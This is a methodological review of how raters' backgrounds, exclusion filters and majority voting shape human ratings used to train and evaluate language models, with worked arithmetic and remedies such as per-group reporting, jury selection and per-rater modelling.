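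Suppose the pool of 300 includes 36 people from the minority, and a filter removes 11 of them and 26 of the other 264 raters. The minority's share falls from 12% to 9.5%. The filter has removed 31% of the minority and 10% of everyone else, a difference that isn't visible in the overall exclusion rate of 12%. The researcher should read the excluded raters' answers. If the 11 people failed a check with an obvious answer, the exclusions may be fair, although confusing instructions could also have caused the failures. If they were excluded for disagreeing, the researcher should put them back in the pool.

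Checks can be designed to avoid this problem. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* used posts on which raters from every country in the study had already agreed, so a view common in one country would not cause someone to fail. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues used prompts with only one relevant response. One prompt asked for a school science essay, and the other options included a recipe and a joke. They removed more than 350 raters who failed several checks of different kinds. One of those checks, an audit of written explanations, is riskier because raters had to write in English, and a careful rater in Brazil could have scored badly for weak English.

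Time limits and language requirements need the same scrutiny. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) included only native English speakers and excluded anyone who took more than 48 minutes, which could remove slow but careful readers. The researchers planned to repeat their analysis without people who scored low on an automated bot check. They could not do this for two of their hypotheses because the anonymised data no longer included those scores. Researchers should keep the reason for each exclusion in the anonymised file, next to the rater's broad demographic group, so that others can test whether a filter changed the result.

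## Do raters' backgrounds change their verdicts?

Raters' backgrounds affect their verdicts, but the average differences between groups are usually small. They can be much larger for particular content, such as insults aimed at women, and people within any one group also disagree a lot. Researchers dispute how much age, gender, ethnicity and politics can explain the disagreement among raters, partly because their studies measured different things.

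Most of the evidence is about whether a text is harmful, and most raters judged one text at a time, so the results do not carry over directly to side-by-side rating.

### Why it matters whether raters saw one response or two

Suppose women rate every response one point more toxic than men do on a five-point scale. A study of single responses will find a clear gender gap. In a side-by-side study, women add the extra point to both responses, so it cancels out:

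(a + g) − (b + g) = a − b

Here a and b are how toxic the two responses seem to men, and g is how much more toxic each seems to women. Men and women would pick the same response as more toxic, even though they disagree about how toxic each one is.

Differences between groups of raters can change which response wins a side-by-side comparison only if the groups react differently to the content of the two responses. For example, if women's scores differ from men's by a point only when a response contains a sexist joke, men and women could disagree about a pair in which one response contains such a joke. Statisticians call a difference that depends on the content an interaction, and one that applies to all content a main effect.

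People tend to see more diversity in a list that includes their own group. This is an interaction between the rater's group and who is on the list, so it would affect side-by-side ratings even if every group of raters were equally generous on average.

### Judgements of fairness and harm

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had American raters judge 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters saw single conversations, not pairs, and answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply. Some questions were about harmful content or misinformation, and others were about unfair bias, such as whether the reply incited hatred against a group. The researchers counted a verdict as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any question.

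Every rater judged every conversation, which is rare. So if one group gives harsher verdicts, it can't be because its members happened to see worse conversations.

The researchers recruited 123 raters and removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 104, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. The published totals show that the researchers excluded 14 of the 61 men (23%) but only 5 of the 62 women (8%), and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latino raters. The excluded raters may have been careless, but the filter could also have removed some who sincerely found every conversation safe.

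The raters' majority verdict differed from that of in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts were usually stricter. They labelled 30% of all the conversations unsafe when most raters called them safe, while the reverse happened for only 4%. The 34% compares the experts with the whole crowd, so it doesn't measure differences between demographic groups. The experts define the guidelines for raters, so they may spot violations that other people miss, or they may be stricter than the public would want.

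Aroyo and colleagues also compared how much raters agreed within each ethnic group, and the results depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most according to a reliability coefficient. On two simpler measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. The researchers concluded that some demographic characteristics influence safety judgements more than others, but that they needed better ways to separate sincere disagreement from rater error.

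#### What "18% less toxic" means

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated how much ratings differ between groups of people in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses, one at a time, from a pool of 1,761. All the prompts related to gender. The responses came from a small model without safety filtering, which was sometimes told, for example, to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. Raters said how much they agreed that each response was toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful.

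According to the paper, men rated responses 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotyped than women did. Tables in the extended version (2025) show that these percentages come from odds ratios, not differences in average scores. The researchers merged the five answer options into three (disagree, neutral and agree), then estimated each group's odds of giving a higher answer. Men's odds for toxicity were 0.821 times women's, or about 18% lower.

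If 40% of women agree that a response is toxic, their odds of agreeing are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 0.821 gives odds of 0.55 for men, or about 35% agreeing. In this example, "18% less toxic" means a gap of about five percentage points.

The table does the same calculation for every difference that reached statistical significance. The last column assumes that 40% of the comparison group agree.

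| Quality | Group and comparison group | Odds ratio | Share of the group who would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Men, compared with women | 0.821 | 35% |
| Stereotyped | Men, compared with women | 0.791 | 35% |
| Sensitive | Conservatives, compared with liberals | 1.279 | 46% |
| Emotionally aware | Conservatives, compared with liberals | 1.271 | 46% |
| Sensitive | Black raters, compared with White raters | 1.582 | 51% |
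| Emotionally aware | Black raters, compared with White raters | 1.436 | 49% |
| Helpful | Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | 0.594 | 28% |

These seven results come from 70 tests, one for each pairing of the 14 rater characteristics with the five qualities. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results at the usual 5% threshold. The gender gap for stereotyping, the ethnic gap for sensitivity and the age gap for helpfulness remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, but the gender gap for toxicity does not.

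People in their fifties found the responses much less helpful than the youngest raters did, but people over 60 hardly differed from the youngest, so helpfulness ratings don't seem to fall steadily with age. Gender, ethnicity and politics had no clear effect on helpfulness ratings, and Germans and Americans did not differ clearly on any quality.

All seven differences are main effects, which would cancel out if the same people compared pairs of responses. For example, Black raters found the responses more emotionally aware overall, but they might still agree with White raters about which of two responses was more aware.

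Ali and colleagues also found that people in the same group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among men and 0.38 among women. Across groups, it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. One woman's rating of a response is therefore only a weak guide to how another woman would rate it.

#### Training on different groups' ratings

The researchers then fine-tuned seven small models on the ratings to see whether the choice of raters affected the models' behaviour. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic responses than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on White raters' ratings than for those trained on Black raters'.

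GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its scores for emotional awareness may reflect some groups' standards more closely than others', so the results don't establish that liberal or White raters produce better models. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the scores 85% of the time on average, but two people can't represent all the groups whose standards were in question.

How the researchers combined the ratings made a bigger difference than whether the ratings came from men or women. They trained models on the same toxicity ratings combined in five ways:

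| How they combined the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings for each response | 0.229 |
| Took a majority vote | 0.158 |
| Used one rater's answer for each response | 0.146 |
| Kept only responses with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement is informative and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

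Part of the benefit could come from more training data, since keeping every rating provides about three times as many ratings as a vote. But averaging also leaves one rating per response and did nearly as well, so a likelier explanation is that voting works badly on a five-point scale with so few raters. Each response had about three raters, who could easily choose three different answers, and the researchers broke ties at random. In that case, a majority vote amounts to picking one rater's answer, which would explain why voting and picking one rater's answer had such similar results.

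This comparison is a good reason to average ratings on a five-point scale instead of taking a vote. It is weaker evidence that any social group's views made the models safer, because it does not show whose ratings the vote discarded.

### Preferences between chatbots

In the HUMAINE study, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models in pairs. Each participant chose a topic and chatted with two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, sending every message to both. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities.

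All three authors work for Prolific, which sells researchers access to participants. The company stands to gain if researchers decide they need demographically varied samples. The authors have published their data, so others can check the analysis.

Age made the most difference. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people and came first in the oldest group in both countries.

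These are interactions because they concern which model each group preferred, not how generously it rated the models overall. They are easy to exaggerate because many of the lower-ranked models had almost the same score, so a slight change in preferences could move one of them several places.

Chance also moves models up and down the ranking, but it probably doesn't explain why age stood out. The study divided people into only three age groups, so each should contain more people than most of the ethnic or political groups and produce a more stable ranking.

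The choice of topics is a bigger problem, as it was in PRISM. If younger and older people asked about different things, rankings could differ by age even if everyone had the same taste in answers. To separate the effects of taste and topic, researchers would have to show people of all ages the same pairs of responses, much as Aroyo and colleagues showed all their raters the same conversations.

The 119,890 judgements cover five qualities, which is about one comparison per participant. A few busy raters are therefore unlikely to dominate a group's results. However, the study provides little evidence of how much individuals vary within a group, because estimating that requires several comparisons from the same person.

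#### Why so many comparisons ended in ties

Participants rated 10% of comparisons as ties overall, but 65% as ties on trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe, or there may have been little in the conversations to judge on these criteria. Most participants were looking for information, and the most common subjects included health, sport, technology and cooking. Everyday conversations like these would probably produce many ties on representational diversity too.

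Tie rates also rose with age. The overall tie rate was 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 and 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. For task performance and reasoning, the rates were 32% and 39%. Older people may see less difference between models, or may be more willing to say they see none.

Petrova and colleagues chose the four narrower qualities after a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 aspects of performance, including cultural awareness, and bias and stereotypes. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers reduced the 30 aspects to four. The halo effect may explain some of this overlap.

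#### Combinations of characteristics

The study's statistical model adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics. It assumes, for example, that being over 55 has the same effect on a Democrat as on a Republican. To test this assumption, the researchers looked at tie rates for every combination of two characteristics.

In the United States, no combination of rater characteristics had a tie rate that differed by more than 2 percentage points from the sum of the characteristics' separate effects. In the United Kingdom, one combination of ethnicity and politics differed by 8.5 points, but some of these groups were tiny, with only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK, for example. Because this check covered how often people declared ties, it does not show whether combinations of characteristics affect which model people prefer.

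### Evidence that background explains little

A simple comparison between groups can mistake one person's habits for those of a whole group. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had 34 Americans label single posts about the 2024 presidential election. Raters further to the right were more likely to label posts as hate speech and slightly less likely to label them as speculation. The strongest link was between political ideology and the "speculation" label, with a Cramér's V of 0.27. (This measure runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.)

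But only three of the raters were Republicans, and each person labelled about 88 posts. Suppose two of the three label 10% of their posts as hate speech, as everyone else does, while the third labels 40%. The Republican rate would be 20%, twice everyone else's. This difference would be highly significant on a standard test, which treats the 264 ratings as if they came from 264 people. Wang and colleagues used this kind of test on about 3,000 ratings, so some of their results could reflect a few individuals.

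A multilevel model guards against this mistake by estimating each rater's own tendency alongside the group difference:

rating = average + group difference + rater's tendency + text's tendency + error

The rater's tendency is how much harsher or more lenient that person is than others in the same group, and the text's tendency is how much worse the text seems to everyone. Under the model, a group difference counts as real only if it is large compared with the usual differences between individuals, so one strict Republican out of three, as in the example, would not be enough.

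#### Four datasets, reanalysed

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) applied this approach to four existing datasets in which people had rated single online comments. They considered raters' demographics and attitudes, hundreds of text features, and interactions between them. Their statistical method pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, and they reported only the effects that clearly remained.

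| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Ratings | Rater characteristics with a consistent main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | Offensiveness | 262 | 13,036 | None |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Hate speech | 1,385 | 17,693 | None |
| D3CODE | Toxicity | 4,309 | 139,379 | How much the rater values protecting vulnerable people |
| CTDP | Offensiveness | 10,958 | 221,087 | Whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment, and whether it should be removed |

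Age, gender, ethnicity and politics had no main effects in the first two datasets. Pei and Jurgens, who collected POPQUORN, had reported differences by age and gender in 2023, but their analysis did not account for each rater's tendency. Maurer and colleagues suggest that this may explain the different results.

For D3CODE, the researchers split the raters into two similar halves and analysed each separately. Valuing the protection of vulnerable people was the only rater characteristic with a main effect in both. For CTDP, they analysed three samples that together made up about 16% of the data. The two characteristics that mattered in all three were raters' opinions about the particular comment they were rating. Someone who thinks a comment should be removed will usually find it offensive, so this result does little to explain why people disagree.

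Some traits interacted with other traits or with a comment's content even where they had no clear effect on their own. In POPQUORN, the number of hateful words in a comment influenced older raters more than younger ones. In the hate speech dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Age has little overall effect when opposite tendencies like these cancel out. In D3CODE, women appeared to give higher ratings than men to comments with slurs related to prostitution.

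Some interactions are accidents, though. In the hate speech dataset, Hindu raters seemed to judge comments that contained slang, misspellings or non-Latin characters differently. But many of these comments had happened to go to Hindu raters, who tended to rate them as not hateful. A search through thousands of possible effects will turn up some coincidences. When the D3CODE raters were split in half, about half of the effects appeared in both groups, so it makes sense to be sceptical of any interaction found only once.

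Background may still affect ratings despite the absence of main effects. Maurer and colleagues describe their method as conservative, and a modest difference between groups could easily go undetected in POPQUORN, which has only 262 raters. Ali and colleagues also allowed for each rater's own tendency and still found differences by gender, ethnicity and politics. They had 1,095 raters, and all their prompts related to gender, a subject on which men and women are more likely to differ.

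#### Similar averages among 550 raters

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found very similar averages across groups. They asked 550 raters, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, to choose the better of two courses of action in everyday dilemmas. In one, a manager who fears layoffs can either admit this to the team or hide it. The raters were therefore comparing two actions rather than two responses from a model.

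The researchers recorded how often people chose the action that showed a particular trait, such as empathy. Women chose the empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%. Americans and English people both chose it 42% of the time. The widest gap between age groups was also for empathy, at 47% for people aged 18 to 34 and 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

People often disagreed about individual dilemmas, so something other than these broad differences must have divided them. But averages over more than 2,000 dilemmas can hide differences between groups. If young people chose empathy more often in dilemmas about work and older people did so in dilemmas about family, both groups could have the same average. Each dilemma had only ten raters, too few to compare groups on a single dilemma. The published averages also aren't broken down by ethnicity or politics.

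#### From groups to individuals

Even a real difference between groups may not help much in predicting how one person will rate a response. Assuming that a person behaves like the average member of their group is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict individual raters' judgements of toxic comments. Adding components for demographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions.

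Maurer and colleagues' models had already learned from each rater's other judgements. Those judgements are probably a better guide to how someone will rate than age or gender is, so demographics had little to add. Background might be more useful for predicting a new rater's judgements. Maurer and colleagues note that demographics improved predictions in some other studies but not in others.

### How small average gaps and large disagreements fit together

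Suppose men and women rate 100 comments on a five-point scale, and ten of the comments contain slurs against women. Women's average rating is one point higher than men's on those ten and the same as men's on the other 90. Within each gender, ratings have a standard deviation of one point.

The average gap over all 100 comments is only 0.1 points, which a researcher could reasonably call negligible. On the ten comments with slurs, however, gender explains a fifth of the variation in ratings:

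0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

The 0.5 is each gender's distance from the combined average, and the 1 is the standard deviation within each gender.

Gender still would not predict individual verdicts very well. If ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen woman would rate one of the ten comments higher than a randomly chosen man would about 76% of the time. The same ratings can therefore support the claims that groups barely differ, that they differ a lot on some content, and that knowing someone's group does little to predict how that person will rate.

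Real differences between groups of raters can also reverse from one kind of text to another. Maurer and colleagues describe research by Sap and colleagues (2022) in which conservative raters gave lower toxicity ratings than others to anti-Black statements, but higher ratings to posts in African American English. Averaging over both kinds of text would hide much of the difference. Comparing them side by side would make it more visible, because conservatives would be more likely than other raters to call a response in African American English more toxic than one containing an anti-Black statement.

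The evidence suggests that differences between groups' average scores are a poor guide to whether raters' backgrounds affect their judgements of diversity. Two groups could have the same average diversity score over 200 pairs and still disagree consistently about the 20 in which one list includes more people from one group's country. Researchers should decide in advance which pairs are likely to divide raters, analyse those pairs separately and check the result with new raters.

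Recruiting equal numbers of men and women does not guarantee a wide range of opinions, because opinions vary so much within each gender. But leaving out a group could remove a reaction that matters for only a few pairs of responses, and the overall average would hardly change.

Combinations of characteristics, such as being both older and conservative, are harder to study. Even with more than 23,000 participants, Petrova and colleagues had fewer than 100 observations for 47% of the combinations of age, ethnicity and politics. A typical study with a few hundred raters could test only one or two combinations that it had specifically recruited for.

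## How a majority of raters outvotes a minority, and what can be done

Suppose raters from one ethnic group mostly prefer response B, while everyone else mostly prefers response A. A researcher who pools all the ratings will report that A is better, and the result won't show that the group disagreed. Majority-group bias is the tendency of pooled ratings to follow the largest social group among the raters, even when another group consistently disagrees.

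The bias has two causes. The rater pool may contain few members of the group, which researchers can fix by recruiting more of them. Majority voting also discards the opinions of outvoted raters, even when the pool matches the population.

### Why adding raters makes it worse

When three random raters judge each pair, a group that makes up 12% of the pool has no rater on 68% of pairs and one rater on 28%. It has a majority, two or more raters, on only 4%.

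Now suppose 80% of the group prefers B, but only 30% of everyone else does. The chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers B is

0.12 × 0.8 + 0.88 × 0.3 = 0.36

B wins a three-person vote if at least two of the raters prefer it:

3 × 0.36² × 0.64 + 0.36³ = 0.30

So B wins about 30% of the time. Researchers normally add raters to make a result more reliable, but here that makes B's defeat more certain.

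| Raters per pair | Chance that B wins |
|---|---|
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 11 | 17% |
| 101 | 0.2% |

B's wins in small panels come from the luck of the draw, and large panels remove the luck.

Recruiting more raters from the minority group helps only a little. If the group made up 4% of the pool, 32% of raters would prefer B. Tripling the group's share to 12% would raise that to 36%, and B would still lose. The group would have to exceed 40% of the pool before B won a vote with many raters.

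Averaging the ratings helps the minority more than counting votes does. Suppose the group members who prefer B give it 1.5, the strongest rating on the scale from the Flan-PaLM study, and every other rating is a slight preference of 0.5 for either A or B. The average is −0.04, so B loses narrowly. If those group members also preferred B by only 0.5, it would lose clearly.

Some outvoted ratings are random errors, and voting has the advantage of removing them. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that a rater chooses the response they really prefer about four times out of five. If three such raters share a preference, their majority vote will match it about 90% of the time. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 papers on disagreement among raters, cites similar evidence that people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language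 tasks.

Researchers can reduce noise in ratings by keeping only strong preferences, rather than only those that raters agree on. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where raters had called one response "much better", because those choices were more stable. This filter removes weak preferences whether or not the majority shares them.

The word "bias" adds to the confusion. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) that a rater whose answers are far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. If that rater knows more than the others about the people a text describes, the average answer may be the prejudiced one.

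### Whose views the majority label matches

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well majority votes represent individual raters. They used three datasets in which people had labelled short texts for hate speech, sentiment (positive or negative) or six emotions. They calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, between each rater's labels and the majority's.

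Many raters agreed little with the majority. For disgust, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3, and for sentiment, more than 450 of the 1,481 raters had similarly low agreement. Each rater's own vote counted towards the majority, so these figures probably overstate how well the majority represented the raters.

The researchers could compare social groups only in the sentiment data. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Men and women did not differ significantly, nor did conservatives, moderates and liberals. The gap between White and Black raters is small compared with the differences between individuals, since the standard deviation within each group was about 0.26. The study can't show why the gap exists. Black raters may have been outvoted because there were few of them, or their labels may have been less consistent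 for some other reason.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. They trained an ordinary classifier, which predicts one rating per comment for all readers, and compared its predictions with individuals' ratings. The average error was 0.87 points for White raters and 1.12 for Black raters. It was only 0.83 for Asian raters, even though they were less than a tenth as numerous as White raters, so being in a small group increases the error only if the group's members rate differently from the majority.

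### Predicting what the target group would say

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) looked for comments where the majority may have overruled the target group, the social group that a text is about or may harm. Most comments in a typical dataset have few or no raters from the target group, so they built a system to predict how members of that group would rate them. They used the same dataset as Gordon and colleagues.

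The system has two parts. One is a language model that reads a comment and identifies the groups it targets. The other reads the comment together with a short description of a rater, such as "a 55-64 year old white female who has a bachelor's degree", and predicts that person's rating. To estimate the target group's opinion, the system predicts the ratings of raters who belong to that group.

The researchers tried two kinds of information about raters. One was demographic, including race, gender, age, education and politics. The other came from a brief survey that asked which kinds of website raters used, whether they had seen or been the target of toxic comments, and whether they thought such comments were a problem. The table shows the average error in points on the five-point scale.

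| Information about the rater | Error on one person's rating | Error on the average rating of a comment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Demographics | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.41 |

Survey answers were as useful as demographics. Three facts about a rater (race, social media use and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem) worked as well as the full set of demographics, with an error of 0.79. Researchers could therefore avoid asking about sexual orientation or religion and lose little accuracy. Race alone gave an error of 0.88, the same as with no information about the rater.

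For members of the target group, the error on individual ratings fell from 0.89 to 0.73, and the error on the group's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. The system was also better at predicting how much group members disagreed with each other.

Some of these gains may come from the model learning to identify individual raters rather than learning how groups rate. More than 91% of the combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to just one rater, and because the researchers split the data by comment, most raters probably appear in both the training and test data. Because so many combinations identify a single rater, the survey answers also protect privacy less than they seem to.

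In a check of 100 comments, the system named exactly the right target groups 58% of the time and at least one of them 81% of the time. Its predictions were among the least accurate for transgender raters, with an average error above 1.24 points. The researchers recommend using the predictions to flag comments for human review or to decide where to collect more ratings, and warn against using them to replace members of the targeted groups.

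### What carries over to comparing responses

The arithmetic applies to any vote, including one on which of two responses is more diverse. The evidence about who gets outvoted applies less directly, because the raters judged single texts, mostly for offensiveness or emotion. If a group is equally strict with both responses, its strictness cancels out in the comparison, so majority-group bias affects side-by-side rating only when groups react differently to what the responses contain.

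Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared side-by-side ratings of chatbot responses from two pools of raters who differed in expertise rather than demographics. The ratings came from a dataset called MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses. The crowdworkers agreed with each other, and so did the experts, on 2,885 pairs. The two pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs.

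Chance could explain that figure. If raters choose the response they really prefer four times out of five, and experts and crowdworkers have the same preferences, the two pools would still choose opposite winners on about 11% of such pairs. Comparing two halves of the crowdworker pool would have shown how much disagreement to expect from chance.

Jha also found that both pools ranked the six models in the same order, because disagreements over individual pairs largely cancelled out in the averages. Jha calculates that switching pools would change the order of at least two models 28% of the time with six models, 86% with ten and almost always with twenty. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the raters agree. Developers also train reward models on the verdicts on individual pairs, where the disagreements remain.

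### Six remedies

#### Publish results by group

The simplest remedy is to report each group's result next to the overall one. In the example, readers would see that 80% of the group preferred B, compared with 30% of everyone else. Prabhakaran and colleagues also ask researchers to publish every rater's individual labels, with demographic information where this can be done responsibly, so that others can run comparisons that weren't planned.

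The main difficulty is recruiting enough raters. If 36 members of the group judge the same pair, the margin of error on that 80% is about 13 percentage points. Different raters also need to judge the same pairs. Jha could not use PRISM because only one participant rated each conversation. Jha also could not use the HelpSteer2 dataset, because its publishers had averaged the ratings and left out rater IDs.

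Publishing the breakdown of results by rater group makes sense whatever else a researcher does, since every other remedy involves a choice that readers can check only if they have the breakdown. The objection is that a developer still has to choose which response to train on. Xu and Jurgens make a similar complaint about research on disagreement, where fairness tests usually report gaps between groups without specifying what a fair result would be.

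#### Give every group equal weight

A researcher can calculate the result for each group and then average the results. If the minority and everyone else count equally, support for B is (80 + 30) / 2, or 55%, and B wins.

But suppose "everyone else" consists of three ethnic groups, each with 30% support for B. Averaging the four groups gives (80 + 30 + 30 + 30) / 4, or 42.5%, and B loses. The result changed only because the raters were grouped differently, so researchers need to justify their choice of groups before they see the results.

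Equal weighting also magnifies errors. In a pool of 300 with 36 raters from the minority, giving the minority half the total weight makes each of its members count about seven times as much as anyone else. A few careless people could change the result. (Post-stratification, which weights groups by their share of a population, would not help B here, because 12% is already the right share.)

#### Give the target group extra weight

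A more selective approach gives a group's opinion extra weight only on responses that concern the group. In the example, B wins only if the group's opinion carries more than 40% of the total weight.

Somebody must first decide which group each response concerns, and as Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found, software often gets this wrong. The researcher must then find enough members of that group willing to rate the responses. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* warns that relying on minority raters can burden them unfairly, especially if the resulting product serves them no better than before. Reading insults about one's own group all day is unpleasant. In countries that persecute a group, its members may not be safe identifying themselves.

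#### Choose a jury

Gordon and colleagues let a system's operator decide whose opinions count. Their software learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The operator then fills the 12 seats on a jury by specifying the jurors' characteristics, for example six women and six men, or four Black women and eight people of any background. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts how every juror would rate the comment, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median jury's result.

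Information about individual raters helped more than information about their groups. The average error was 0.90 for the ordinary classifier, 0.81 for a version given only raters' groups and 0.61 for the full system. The error for Black raters fell from 1.12 to 0.65, close to the 0.60 for White raters.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse 16 of the designs. About three-quarters of the jury members were non-White, 2.9 times the share among the original dataset's raters, who were 74% White. Most moderators aimed for diversity or equal representation, and many gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments targeted. Using these juries instead of the ordinary classifier changed 13.6% of decisions on whether a comment was toxic, mostly for comments that raters had disagreed on.

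That percentage probably overstates the effect of who was on the jury. The jury system was also a different, more accurate model, so it would have changed some decisions even with the original mix of raters. A comparison with a 74% White jury in the same system would have separated the two effects.

A side-by-side study could use real raters instead of predictions. Twelve raters per pair cost four times as much as three, but the researcher knows who is on each panel. The composition can easily determine the verdict. With four seats for the group in the example, B gets 5.6 of the 12 votes on average, and with five seats it gets 6.1. Gordon and colleagues included a tool that finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. That change would be worth reporting in any study of this kind.

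One objection is that someone has to pick the jury. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein note that this person may not recognise which group a text targets, or may favour jurors likely to agree with them. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user could exclude a group on purpose, and that a platform could blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility. They suggest publishing every jury's composition and letting affected people challenge it, as lawyers in American courts can object to the removal of a juror. Someone would still choose the jury, but others could see what they chose. An ordinary majority vote also involves a choice of jury, because it counts the votes of whoever happened to sign up.

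#### Model each rater separately

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a model to predict each rater's label and took a vote only at the end. The model has a separate final layer for each rater and uses the same earlier layers for all of them.

They argue that taking a majority vote among raters before training can make the labels contradict each other, even when each rater is consistent. Suppose two posts contain the same insult. If most of the first post's raters find it hateful and most of the second post's raters do not, the model learns that the insult both is and isn't hate speech.

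The researchers tested modelling each rater separately on 27,665 posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed hate speech and false alarms. The method scored 59.5 at predicting the majority label, compared with 57.3 for training directly on majority labels. On six emotions, it was better for two and worse for four. When the researchers kept only raters with more than 1,000 labels, it was better for four and worse for two, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The method's clearest advantage was in predicting which texts people would disagree about.

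Computing time hardly increased, but the method needs a lot of data from each person. The hate speech raters had labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, whereas a rater in a side-by-side study might judge a few dozen pairs. A detailed model of one person's opinions on sensitive subjects is also a privacy risk.

Keeping raters separate doesn't protect a minority if the system then takes a majority vote of the predictions. The researchers suggest that future systems could use only the best-performing raters' predictions, but they also warn that dropping people who often disagree with the majority could marginalise minorities further. If "best-performing" means closest to the majority, the suggestion would exclude those same people.

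#### Group raters by how they vote

People who share a demographic label often disagree, so some researchers ignore the labels and group raters by how similar their answers are. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) calculated how often each pair of raters agreed on texts they had both labelled, then used a standard clustering method to sort the raters into groups. The method needs no personal information beyond an anonymous ID. In a dataset of Nigerian Pidgin posts, it sorted 11 raters into three groups.

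The researchers collected 40 datasets in 18 languages, but could cluster the raters in only 15 of the datasets. In the rest, the same few people had labelled every text, so each person counted as their own cluster. Training one model per cluster worked better than training one per rater in 11 of the 15 datasets, partly because clusters pool the labels of raters who contributed very few.

But the system takes a majority vote of the clusters, so if one cluster of three consistently disagrees with the other two, it is outvoted. Although a small cluster gets as many votes as a large one, the researchers score the result against the original majority labels, so a good score still means that the system predicted what most raters said.

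Clusters can also reflect how strict raters are rather than what they value. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) sorts 348 raters of English texts into three clusters, which labelled 22%, 44% and 64% of texts as sexist. The strictest cluster was the smallest and agreed least with the majority. For the Spanish raters, a statistical test supported two clusters, but this grouping put people who called 7% of texts sexist together with people who called 89% sexist. Three clusters fitted individual raters better, so the number of clusters is partly a matter of judgement.

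Strictness would mostly cancel out in side-by-side rating, so clusters of raters would have to differ in which responses they preferred. One cluster might favour long lists and another names from many countries. Such clusters would be more interesting, but finding them requires raters to judge many of the same pairs. If each rater judges a random 20 of 200 pairs, two raters will share only about two. A study that plans to cluster its raters should show all of them the same 50 or more pairs.

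### Should affected people have more say?

Several of these remedies assume that some opinions should count for more than others. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein defend this for statements that may stereotype, demean or otherwise harm a group. Spelled out, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a statement harms a group depends partly on how people use the words and what members of the group experience.
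2. Members usually know more about this than other people do.
3. Members also suffer most if the verdict is wrong.
4. A majority vote takes no account of either their knowledge or what they have at stake.
5. Their judgement should therefore count for more than their share of the vote.

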